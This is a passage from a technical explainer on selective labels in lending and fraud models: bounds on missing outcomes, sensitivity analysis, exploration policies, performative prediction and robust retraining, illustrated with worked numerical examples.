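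All of these methods stop working if a firm replaces its reviewers with one AI agent that applies one rule. The decision would then be the same whichever reviewer might have received the case, so Cov(D, Z) would be zero and the formula would give no answer. This is an inference from the method's conditions, since none of these studies examined such a change. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) supports it indirectly. In its model of hiring decisions, an algorithm can learn to correct human bias because human judgments are inconsistent. Without enough of that noise, the algorithm codifies the bias or makes it worse. A firm that is about to automate its reviews should therefore keep the old decisions, with a record of who made each one and how cases were assigned. It could also assign cases at random among several agents of differing strictness, though that would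 be a form of random release.

### How good or bad could the blocked cases be?

A firm whose software makes every decision has no reviewers to compare, but it can still calculate the lowest and highest possible fraud rates. Suppose it blocks 10% of payments, and 1% of the rest turn out to be fraudulent. The frauds it let through make up 0.9% of all payments. The total fraud rate is 0.9% if every blocked payment was legitimate and 10.9% if every one was fraudulent.

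Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. The range is ten percentage points wide because the firm blocks 10% of payments, and ten times as much data would not shrink it. The same records are consistent with any precision from 0 to 1 and any recall from 0 to 0.92.

Wide ranges can still settle some decisions. Suppose past reviewers approved 80 of 100 applicants with identical files, and 76 of them repaid. Even if the other 20 would all have defaulted, 76% of the group would have repaid. A model that refuses everyone with such a file is therefore less accurate than one that accepts them all, whatever the missing outcomes are.

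*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Each decision rule is judged by its error in each of two groups and by the gap in how it treats them. A rule is on the frontier if no alternative improves one of these three measures without worsening another. The frontier is legally relevant because, under American employment law, a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

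Their first result holds for any pattern of missing outcomes, but only when accuracy is measured as the share of correct classifications and fairness as the gap between the groups' approval rates. Approval rates don't depend on repayment, so the missing outcomes affect only accuracy. The researchers give a test of whether some possible set of missing outcomes would put an existing yes-or-no rule on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

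If outcomes are missing at random and every kind of case had some chance of being observed, researchers can locate the frontier exactly, for any measures of accuracy and fairness, and estimate it with inverse propensity weighting. The October 2026 draft is purely theoretical. Software and applications to real data are still in development, so nobody yet knows how often the first test would be conclusive for a real lender.

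### Limiting how different the blocked cases can be

Few people would believe either extreme for a real fraud system. A sensitivity analysis replaces them with a stated limit on how much blocked cases can differ from allowed ones with the same recorded features. Mansouri limits the odds, which are the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. If p is the fraud rate among allowed payments and Γ is the limit, the rate among similar blocked payments lies between

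p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

When Γ is 1, the two rates are equal and outcomes are missing at random. The table applies the upper formula to the firm that blocks 10% of its payments, as if all payments had the same features. Except in the last row, it also assumes that blocked payments are no safer than allowed ones.

| Limit on the odds (Γ) | Fraud among blocked payments | Fraud among all payments |
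|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1% to 4.8% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| 20 | 1% to 16.8% | 1.0% to 2.6% |
| 100 | 1% to 50.3% | 1.0% to 5.9% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0.9% to 10.9% |

The middle column is also the range for the system's precision. To claim that most blocked payments are fraudulent, the firm would have to argue that their odds of fraud are more than 99 times those of allowed payments. In Manapat's invented example of a million payments, they are about 356 times as high. A good fraud model separates blocked from allowed payments sharply, so a small Γ is defensible only for payments that look the same in the firm's records, not for the two groups as a whole.

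The methods of Mansouri and of Rambachan and colleagues both require some chance of observing every kind of case, which a strict threshold rules out. With such a threshold, p is a guess extrapolated from other cases, and Γ limits the distance from that guess.

### Reporting a sensitivity analysis

Rambachan and colleagues analysed 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Their limit applies to the default rate instead of the odds, so a limit of 2 means that unfunded applicants would have defaulted at most twice as often as funded applicants with the same recorded features.

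One credit score had a mean squared error of 0.143 if funded and unfunded applicants had no hidden difference, and between 0.138 and 0.182 if that difference had a limit of 2. This error is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0). The score's AUC was 0.637 with no hidden difference and between 0.575 and 0.705 with a limit of 1.5, which ranges from barely useful to fairly good.

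The researchers also asked whether the score was less accurate for poorer applicants. With no hidden difference, its error was 0.169 for applications below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. As the limit on the hidden difference rises, the ranges for the two groups widen. They begin to overlap at 1.69, the breakdown value, where the data no longer support the conclusion that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants. Anyone who doubts the disparity therefore has to argue that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The conclusion also depends on the measure, because the two groups had almost the same AUC even with no hidden difference.

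The choice of limit can change who gets a loan. The researchers built a second score that assumed the worst default rates allowed by a limit of 2. If the bank had funded only the safest third of applications, switching to that score would have changed the decision for 10.1% of them.

These results are more useful as an example of how to report such findings than as evidence about the bank. The error of 0.143 is strangely large. Only 2% of funded loans default, so predicting a 2% risk for everyone would give an error of about 0.02 on those loans. The analysis also assumes that unfunded applicants were never safer than similar funded ones, but some of them had turned the bank down, and people with a better offer elsewhere may well be safer borrowers.

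A firm reporting such an analysis should give the result assuming no hidden difference, the range of results under several limits on that difference, and the breakdown value. It should then give evidence on whether hidden differences could plausibly be as large as the breakdown value. It should report sampling error separately because, unlike the range, sampling error shrinks as data accumulate.

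Some of that evidence can come from other debts. Suppose 95% of a lender's accepted borrowers either default on both a credit card and the lender's loan or default on neither, and that the same percentage would hold for refused applicants. If 20% of refused applicants defaulted on a card, then between 15% and 25% would have defaulted on the loan. The weak point is the assumption that the percentage is the same for both groups, which nobody can test on people who never had the loan.

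Knowing the overall rate of bad cases would help even more. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses this approach for breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with cancer. It sets the overall rate at 2%, based on national statistics, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested.

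The same subtraction works for the firm that blocks 10% of payments. If total fraud is 3%, the blocked payments account for 2.1 percentage points of it, so 21% of them are fraudulent, but if total fraud is 2%, only 11% are. A small error in the overall rate therefore greatly changes the estimate for blocked payments, and no national statistics show what share of the payments attempted at a particular shop are fraudulent.

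### The largest errors

A model's average error can look acceptable even if the model is badly wrong about a few people. Mansouri therefore studies tail risk, here the average squared error among the 5% of cases where the model does worst. For yes-or-no outcomes, Mansouri derives the exact range of tail risks that the data allow, given a value of Γ and assuming that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

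In LendingClub applications from 2012, which model looked best depended on whether the comparison covered only accepted applicants or all applicants. Among accepted applicants, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail risk of three models, at 0.661. Across all applicants, it had the highest, at 0.813, compared with 0.805 for an ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The estimates for all applicants assume no hidden differences between accepted and rejected applicants, and they extrapolate to the many applicants below the lender's minimum credit score.

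Mansouri also tested the method on loans with known outcomes by hiding about 55% of them, in 20 ways, so that the true limit was 3. With an assumed limit of 1, the method ranked every pair of models, but 16 of the 120 rankings were wrong. With a limit of 3, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs at the 5% level, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. For each model and tail level, the estimated ranges contained the true tail risk in 11 to 14 of the 20 trials. After Mansouri widened the ranges to allow for estimation error, they contained it in 19 or 20.

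If a firm can look up some hidden outcomes, it should choose the ones that would narrow the range most. Mansouri ranks cases by how uncertain the outcome is and how much it would change the model's large errors, divided by the cost of finding out. In the test, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while a random selection removed 16%.

This works only for outcomes that already exist. A fraud team could use such a ranking to decide which cardholders to phone and ask whether a blocked payment was theirs, without letting any payment through. A lender can't find out the same way whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because the loan was never made.

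A model can have low tail risk and still not be worth using. If a model gives everyone a 50% risk, its squared error is exactly 0.25 on every case, so its error is known even where outcomes are missing. This model has a lower tail risk than any model Mansouri fitted, but it doesn't distinguish between applicants.

### When every reviewer refuses

Differences between reviewers provide no evidence about applicants whom all of them refuse. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using the reviewers' agreement as a label. They train a model to predict the reviewers' decisions. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of receiving the decision that would reveal its outcome, they assume the reviewers are right and add the case to the training data with the outcome the reviewers expected. In lending,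 if reviewers approve fewer than one in 20 applicants of a certain kind, this method labels the refused ones as defaulters. This is narrower than labelling every refusal as a default, because it leaves out refused applicants on whom reviewers disagree.

The researchers tried this on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Of the 83,311 referrals in the records, the experiments used only the first for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within two years, which the records show only for investigated calls. The extra labels made little difference to measured performance, probably because staff rarely dismissed a type of call almost unanimously. They helped much more in partly simulated data, where a model trained only on investigated calls made poor predictions for calls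 that staff would confidently dismiss. But the researchers had built that simulation so that confident dismissals were always correct, which means it can't show how often real experts are right when they agree.

Agreement is weak evidence if the reviewers share a mistake. Suppose 1,000 applicants have no credit history, and reviewers approve only 30 of them, of whom 27 repay. The rule labels the other 970 as defaulters. The training data then contain 973 defaults in 1,000, even though 90% of the borrowers repaid. Those 30 may have been unusually good applicants, but their record is the only real evidence about the group, and the 970 assumed labels outweigh it. If engineers put the same labels in the test data, a model that repeats the reviewers' mistake will score well. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions to future work.

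Reviewers who follow the same manual or see the same risk score before deciding are more likely to make the same mistakes. Their agreement is then little more evidence than a single reviewer's opinion.

Keeping experts' opinions separate from real outcomes is safer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. A model that counts all such deaths as failures to recover mostly learns to predict when doctors withdraw life support. Of the 2,497 patients in the study, 1,429 had outcomes that were unknowable for this or a similar reason. Three to five experts independently estimated each of those patients' chances of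 recovery had treatment continued.

Shen and colleagues tested models against real outcomes for patients whose outcomes were known and, separately, against experts' estimates for the rest. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could give very different probabilities for the others. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. Combining the two results into a single score would have hidden that trade-off and treated the experts' guesses as facts. A fraud team could do the same by taking a sample of blocked payments and asking several analysts to estimate, independently and without seeing the model's score, how likely each payment was to be fraudulent.

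## How much risk should be taken in order to learn?

If a lender approves a few applicants it expects to lose money on, it learns how such people repay and can use that knowledge to assess everyone who applies later. Researchers call this choice between gaining information and acting on the best current estimate the exploration-exploitation trade-off. They usually study it as a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and sees only the payout of the machine played. Refusing an applicant corresponds to playing a machine that always pays nothing, since the lender earns nothing and doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

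### What a trial loan is worth

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the lender's objective as the expected value of

a₀(y₀ − c) + γa₁(y₁ − c) + γ²a₂(y₂ − c) + …

For each applicant, a is 1 if the lender approves and 0 if not, and y is now 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The break-even repayment rate is c. If c is 0.8, the lender gains 0.2 on a loan that is repaid and loses 0.8 on a default. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later results count for less.

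Suppose everyone in a new group looks the same to a lender, and the group's repayment rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The expected rate is 0.7, so the next loan loses 0.1 on average. A lender who considers only the next loan refuses it and learns nothing about the group, so the calculation is the same for every later applicant and the lender refuses them all.

If the rate is 0.9, the lender gains 0.1 per loan on average, so with γ at 0.99, lending to all future applicants is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99), or 10. If the rate is 0.5, a lender who knows this refuses everyone and gets 0. Knowing the rate is therefore worth 5 on average, which is 50 times the expected cost of one trial loan.

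One loan isn't enough to learn the rate, though. A single repayment raises the probability of the better rate from 50% to 64%, and the next loan still has a negative expected return. Suppose the lender instead makes ten trial loans and continues only if at least eight borrowers repay. The trial costs 0.96 after discounting. A group with a repayment rate of 0.9 passes 93% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5 passes 5% of the time. Allowing for those errors, the lending that follows is worth 3.46, so the whole plan gains 2.5. The lender could do slightly better by ending the trial after the third default, because the group can no longer pass.

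Less patient lenders should run shorter trials. If γ is 0.95, knowing the rate is worth only 1, and the ten-loan trial loses 0.34. Lending until the first default and then stopping permanently still gains 0.06. The discount applies per applicant, not per year, so a lender with thousands of applicants a day has a γ very close to 1 and much more reason to experiment.

### Starting lenient and tightening

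Wei works out the best policy for a group whose members have no distinguishing features. The lender keeps track of the number of outcomes so far, n, and the estimated repayment rate, p. The value of the best policy, V(n, p), is either zero, if the lender stops lending, or

p − c + γ[p V(n + 1, p⁺) + (1 − p) V(n + 1, p⁻)],

whichever is larger. Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the new estimates after a repayment and after a default. The expected result of the next loan is p − c, and the rest is the value of being better informed afterwards. The lender should approve as long as the total is positive, even if p − c is not.

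Wei proves that the lowest acceptable estimate rises towards c as outcomes accumulate. With c at 0.8 and γ at 0.99, a lender that considers every repayment rate from 0 to 1 equally likely has an estimate of 0.5 and should lend. If 50 of 100 borrowers have repaid, its estimate is still 0.5, but it should refuse, because the true rate is almost certainly below 0.8.

Even this policy can permanently stop lending to a good group. If the lender's very first borrower defaults, its estimate of the repayment rate falls to one-third and the next loan has an expected loss of 0.47. Learning the exact rate would be worth only 0.27, so the lender stops for good. A group with a true rate of 0.9 has a 10% chance of being cut off this way. The policy is still optimal because it maximises the discounted sum, and correcting a wrong estimate sometimes costs more than it is worth. Wei shows that a lender should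 always leave some chance of approval if it cares instead about its average result over an endless series of applicants, with no discounting.

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to applicants with different features. If there are only a few combinations of features, the lender runs a separate policy for each. This quickly becomes expensive, since ten trial loans for each of 1,000 combinations would mean 10,000 loans. For larger problems, a classifier supplies the estimates. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the separate policies consistently earned more than the alternatives without any tuning. For the classifier version, Wei makes the weaker claim that its results depended less on the choice of settings.

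### Why a fixed threshold stays stuck

An ordinary scorecard applies the same cutoff to every estimate, even one based on little evidence. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove that retraining may never correct such a rule if it starts out too strict. Many training algorithms change a model only when it makes errors on its training data, and a strict model may make none on the few people it approves.

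Researchers illustrated the problem with simulated FICO scores and a lender that breaks even when 70% of its loans are repaid. The lender starts with a cutoff between 500 and 800, trains a model on the repayments and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70%. Starting cutoffs of 650 or more produced essentially useless rules, while more lenient ones could lead to nearly optimal rules. The researchers sampled 10,000 scores for each cutoff to show that a shortage of data did not cause the useless rules.

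Their remedy is an "exploring" policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The lender then corrects for the unequal chances with inverse propensity weighting. One version approves everyone with a score of zero or more, and anyone with a negative score s with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The probability is 27% at a score of −1, 12% at −2 and 2% at −4. The best rule may still be a fixed threshold, but the lender needs some randomness to find it.

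Kilbertus and colleagues also tested the idea on Florida criminal records, simulating parole decisions in which only released people had outcomes. The fixed-threshold policy did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies were ahead, even counting what they had lost by exploring. Their release rates also differed less between white people and others. The experiment treats the recorded outcomes as complete, although the researchers acknowledge that the records probably had selective labels too.

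A lottery can give two identical applicants different decisions. Wei's policy needs no lottery, but it gives early applicants a benefit of the doubt that identical later applicants don't get, which Wei calls "sequence unfairness".

### Choosing which cases to investigate

Fraud investigators face a similar choice, which *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes as an exploration problem over which cases to verify. An uninvestigated case, unlike a refused loan, has an outcome that staff could look up, but their time is scarce.

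Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated this practice and found that it can leave the model permanently wrong. They propose drawing claims at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities, so that a claim rated at 10% is five times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 2%. In the simulations, the model appeared to learn the right relationship this way. They also prove that the model's average estimates converge under any selection strategy of this general kind, so a model that has stopped changing may still be wrong. They have only conjectured the conditions under which the estimates converge to the right answer.

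Revelas and colleagues compared their method with Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method. Thompson sampling divides claims into groups, draws a plausible fraud rate for each group based on what it has learned so far, and investigates a claim from the group with the highest draw. In the simulations, it learned low fraud rates inefficiently, presumably because groups that look safe seldom produce the highest draw and each group's estimate uses only that group's cases.

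Tax authorities have the same problem on a large scale. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, in addition to the returns it suspects. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, report that the IRS trains its main risk model only on the random audits. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one system could both collect unpaid tax and estimate the total unpaid.

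Always auditing the returns with the largest predicted adjustments raised revenue well but gave substantially biased estimates of total unpaid tax. A small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias. An "optimistic" bandit method, which favours returns with uncertain predictions, audited more high earners because the model's errors were larger for them, but it collected no more money. Henderson and colleagues designed a method that groups returns by predicted adjustment, favours the riskier groups and draws at random within each. It collected about as much as the other methods, and its estimates were unbiased but varied more from sample to sample.

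Exploration doesn't always find more fraud. Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, compared ways of choosing which cases an analyst should check. Some methods spent the first 100 checks on cases that would improve the model, then switched to the cases most likely to be fraud. These methods never made up for the frauds they missed at the start, and checking the most likely cases throughout did as well as any other method.

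This is a fair warning against exploring for its own sake, but the test favored the simple approach. Each model began with labels for a 1% sample of the data, so it didn't have to overcome gaps left by an earlier model's choices. The pool of cases was also fixed, so no new kind of fraud could appear, and only one of the three datasets contained card fraud. Random audits are worthwhile when a firm needs to know its total losses or suspects that its model has a blind spot.

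### What theory can guarantee

*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) studies a choice between two actions, where one reveals the results of both and the other reveals nothing. The learner normally takes the uninformative action, but in each round it has a small probability κ of starting a test of the informative one. The test continues as long as the informative action has done better than the other since the test began.

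Over T rounds, the learner's regret, meaning how much worse it does than if it had always taken the better action, is of the order of

1/κ + κT.

The first term is the loss from discovering too late that the informative action is better, and the second is the loss from unnecessary tests. Ignoring constants, a test rate of 0.1 over 10,000 rounds gives 10 + 1,000, and a rate of 0.001 gives 1,000 + 10. A rate of 0.01 gives the minimum, 100 + 100. In general, the best rate for T rounds is about 1/√T, and no method can make regret grow more slowly than √T. A firm with more cases should therefore test more of them in total, but a smaller share.

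Fraud teams with a backlog can also choose the order in which they review cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the order and sees a label only when it predicts 1. If one of the rules under consideration is always right, the number of mistakes on n cases stays below a fixed limit, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly with √n, or grows in proportion to n, depending on how complex the set of rules is. In earlier work by Raman and colleagues, an opponent chose the order, and the logarithmic pattern did not occur. For a million cases, √n is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14, so choosing the order can make a large difference.

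Real repayment isn't so predictable, since two people with identical files can behave differently. Devale and colleagues show that when no rule is always right, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule grows roughly with √n or in proportion to n, instead of staying within a fixed limit or growing logarithmically.

In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) study a learner that can abstain, as a fraud system does when it passes a case to a person. An adversary plants some of the cases, and the learner is penalized for abstaining only on the others. Over T cases, their algorithm can keep both mistakes and penalized abstentions to the order of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million cases, that is about 32,000 before constants. They also prove that every algorithm must sometimes make on the order of at least √T mistakes or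 √T penalized abstentions.

They obtain nearly the same guarantees when the learner sees a label only if it makes a prediction. In their model, a prediction of either kind reveals the label, whereas blocking a payment hides whether it was fraudulent. The result therefore applies better to a system that flags payments for people to investigate than to one that blocks them outright.

### Delay, change and who pays

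Wei's model assumes that the lender sees each outcome before the next applicant arrives. If the lender in the ten-loan example had to refuse 100 applicants while it waited for results, the plan's gain would fall from 2.5 to 0.3. If it had to refuse 150, the plan would lose 0.2.

Firms can sometimes pay to get labels sooner, for instance by phoning cardholders instead of waiting for disputes. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) proves that speeding up a random selection of labels increases the effective sample size by the number selected. If the labels that arrive on time are as informative as 500 complete cases, speeding up another 500 doubles the effective sample size. The guarantee doesn't apply if a team picks the most informative cases, because those cases don't represent the full set.

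Wei also assumes that a group's repayment rate never changes. A lender that stopped lending to a group during a recession would not notice when the group's repayment rate recovered, so if rates can change, some exploration has to continue indefinitely. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) compares two ways of scheduling this exploration: cycling through the options in a fixed order, and favouring options that have revealed changes before. The second detected roughly 6% to 24% more changes. But its regret over 50,000 rounds was 3,083, compared with 3,055 for the fixed order, so detecting more changes did not improve the overall result.

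The objective also counts every refusal as zero, because nobody can observe what a refused applicant lost. Wei notes that c could reflect borrowers' interests as well as the lender's, including the damage that a default does to a credit record, but that these are harder to measure. Including borrowers' interests can reverse the decision. In the ten-loan trial, three borrowers default on average. If each default harms the borrower by 0.5, on the same scale as the lender's loss of 0.8, the plan changes from a gain of 2.5 to a loss of 1.6. Counting the benefits to borrowers who repay would raise the plan's value.

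The borrowers harmed while a lender learns are mostly not the ones who benefit from what it learns. Early applicants get loans more easily under Wei's policy, but they are also the ones who default while the lender finds out whether their group is a good risk. Later applicants benefit from what the lender found. A lender could forgive the debts of trial borrowers who default. If borrowers knew this in advance, though, fewer might repay, and the trial would no longer measure how people repay ordinary loans.

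## Does retraining settle down when people respond to the model?

People's behaviour depends partly on how lenders judge and charge them. Applicants pay down their credit cards before applying, and borrowers charged a high interest rate find it harder to keep up with their payments. Prediction is called performative when deploying a model changes the population it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and asked whether a firm that keeps retraining on new data eventually reaches a model it no longer needs to change.

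### Stable and optimal forecasts

Suppose a lender forecasts a single default rate, θ, for a group of similar borrowers, and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. With a forecast of zero, the lender charges its lowest interest rate and 12% of borrowers default. Each percentage point added to the forecast increases the interest charged, which raises the actual default rate by 0.2 points, so the actual default rate is 0.12 + 0.2θ.

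Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes the lender would see after deploying model θ. In the simplest form of retraining, which they call repeated risk minimisation, the lender deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and replaces the model with the one that has the lowest average loss on those data. If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the best new forecast is the default rate just observed.

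A lender that starts with a forecast of 12% sees 14.4% of borrowers default. It raises its forecast to 14.4% and sees 14.9% default. Each round of retraining brings the forecast closer to 15%. A model that forecasts 15% is called stable, because exactly 15% of borrowers then default and retraining returns the same model.

An optimal model has the lowest loss on the distribution that it induces. The stable forecast has an average squared error of 0.1275. If the lender forecast 10%, 14% of borrowers would default. The forecast would be too low, but the error would fall to 0.122 because cheaper loans lead to fewer defaults. The optimal forecast is about 3.3%, with an error of 0.119. A lender that retrained after using this forecast would see 12.7% of borrowers default and raise its forecast.

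The optimal model can treat some borrowers worse than the stable model does. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, two types of coin respond to forecasts by landing the predicted way more often. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts heads 75% of the time for one type and 25% for the other, which matches the true rates. The optimal model forecasts 83% and 17%, while the true rates are 77% and 23%. Its exaggerated forecasts push the outcomes toward the extremes, where they are easier to predict. A lender that did the same would improve its model's score by overcharging its riskier borrowers and causing extra defaults.

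### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ / γ < 1.

The sensitivity, ε, is the furthest the population can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. This movement is the earth mover's distance between the old and new populations, which is the smallest average distance that cases would have to shift to turn one into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. The larger γ is, the more sharply the loss must rise on either side of the best model.

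The ratio β/γ limits how far the best model can move when the population moves by one unit. The product εβ/γ limits how far the next model can move when the current one moves by one unit. If that product is below 1, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the interest-rate example, β and γ are both 2 and the product is 0.2, so the distance falls from 3 percentage points to 0.6 and then to 0.12.

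Now suppose the lender responds to a higher forecast by making smaller loans, which are easier to repay. The actual default rate is 0.33 − 1.2θ, or zero if that is negative. A forecast of 15% is still stable, but a lender that starts at 14% and retrains on each result sees default rates of 16.2%, 13.6%, 16.7%, 12.9% and 17.5%. Each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the forecasts end up alternating between 0% and 33%.

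The lender could raise γ by penalising large forecasts, a technique called regularisation. If the penalty is θ², the best new forecast is half the observed default rate. Retraining then converges, but to a forecast of 10.3% when 20.6% of borrowers default. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful stable models.

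They also prove that once the product is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This is true even if the loss is quadratic and people respond linearly to the model. It is a worst-case result for models with many parameters. Anyone who knew the formula in the smaller-loans example could find the 15% with a little algebra, but a real lender doesn't know how its borrowers will respond.

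The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can also converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated lending to 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten features (such as the number of open credit lines) to look safer without becoming more likely to repay. Their settings imply that the theorem covers only sensitivities below about 0.027. Retraining settled within a few rounds at 0.01, the only value they tested below that limit, and at other small values, but it diverged at large ones.

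Real lenders also retrain on finite samples, so each new model has the sampling error of its own batch plus part of the error in the model that produced the batch. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence regions that include both, and finds in experiments that ordinary ones can miss the stable model far too often. Suppose people respond linearly, the product is 0.8, so each model inherits 80% of the previous model's error, and every batch has the same sampling error. After many rounds, the total standard error is 1 / √(1 − 0.8²), or 1.67 times that of one batch. A 95% range based only on the latest batch would then contain the stable value about 76% of the time.

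Retraining can converge to the worst available model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which, with the constants β and γ set to 1, the loss is θ²/2 − θz and the population responds with z = 0.75θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to zero. But the loss after the population responds is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. A firm that starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.25, and every retraining raises that loss toward zero. The firm wouldn't discover this by comparing models on its latest data, because the new model always has a lower loss on that data than the old one.

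### Guarding against the missing outcomes

The convergence theorem assumes that the lender sees outcomes for everyone in D(θ), not just for the people it accepts. When some outcomes are missing, retraining can go wrong even if nobody responds to the model. In the example by Valdrighi and colleagues, every applicant would repay, but the lender refuses 90% of them.

The researchers' remedy, robust retraining, keeps refused applicants in the training data. For each of them, it starts with an interval from l to u that contains the probability of repayment. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss if the applicant would repay and ℓ₀ its loss if the applicant would default, and let Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. If the repayment probability is α, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + αΔ. This is a straight line in α, so the worst case is at one end of the interval. The method uses a smooth version of it,

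ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

which is higher than the exact worst case by at most log 2, or 0.69. Accepted applicants keep their ordinary loss, and the lender retrains on the total.

For a logistic regression, this amounts to assigning each refused applicant a repayment probability within the interval. The more confident the model's refusal, the higher the probability that training assigns. If the interval is 10% to 40%, for example, an applicant with a forecast 12% chance of repayment is treated as 29% likely to repay, and one with a forecast 1% chance is treated as 34% likely.

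Valdrighi and colleagues prove that robust retraining stays within a certain distance of the model that would be stable if the lender saw every outcome. For a logistic regression, the gap that opens up in one round is at most

(R / γ) × average interval width,

where R is the largest possible length of an applicant's feature vector and accepted applicants count as having a width of zero. If the lender refuses 60% of applicants and their intervals have an average width of 0.1, the average is 0.06. If κ is the largest gap that any one round can produce, the distance from the stable model eventually stays below κ / (1 − εβ/γ). That is 1.25κ when the product is 0.2, and 10κ when it is 0.9. The proof doesn't establish that robust retraining itself settles down.

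Past acceptances can narrow the intervals if similar people have similar chances of repaying. The researchers assume that the repayment probability changes by at most Lₓ for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. Suppose the only feature is a credit score and Lₓ is two percentage points per score point. If 70% of accepted applicants with a score of 60 repaid, someone with a score of 50 has a repayment probability between 50% and 90%. If an earlier, more lenient model also accepted people with a score of 52 and 58% of them repaid, that range narrows to 54% to 62%.

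Data on previously accepted applicants remains useful only while people with the same features keep repaying at the same rate. If repayment also depends on the model, for instance because the model sets the interest rate, the method widens the intervals from old data according to how much the model has changed since that data was collected.

The width of the intervals can determine who gets a loan. In the example where everyone would repay, ordinary retraining pushed the model's one parameter to its maximum of 3, although the right value was 0. With intervals of 0–100%, robust retraining lowers it to 0.105, but the lender still refuses the same 90% of applicants because it estimates their chance of repaying at 47% and requires 50%. These applicants are two units away from the accepted ones, who all repaid, so an Lₓ of 0.15 narrows their interval to 70–100%. Robust retraining then sets the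 parameter to 0, and the lender accepts everyone. If the lender can only justify an Lₓ of 0.45, it still refuses the 90%.

### A simulated lender

Valdrighi and colleagues tested robust retraining on simulated loans, with credit scores and repayment rates based on FICO data. In each of 400 rounds, the lender had 100,000 applicants, retrained a logistic regression and accepted anyone with at least a 50% forecast chance of repaying. A fairness penalty discouraged it from giving Black and white applicants different average scores. In the main experiment, each applicant's credit score changed in response to the model by

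50 × (true repayment probability − 0.5) × forecast repayment probability.

Scores therefore rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, by up to 25 points.

Robust retraining had about the same loss as an imaginary lender that saw every outcome, and its model ended up closer to that lender's stable model than any alternative. Retraining on accepted applicants alone did worse, and using the last three rounds of data instead of just the last one barely helped. A doubly robust method diverged, probably because the fixed threshold gave refused applicants no chance of acceptance. The average width of the intervals for refused applicants soon fell to about 0.1 and later to 0.08.

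These narrow intervals depended on knowing Lₓ, which was 0.15 in the simulation. A lender can't work it out from accepted applicants, because different values may fit their outcomes equally well. The researchers therefore also tried wrong values, including one estimated by accepting 2,000 applicants at random:

| Lₓ used | Loss | Distance from the stable model |
|---|---|---|
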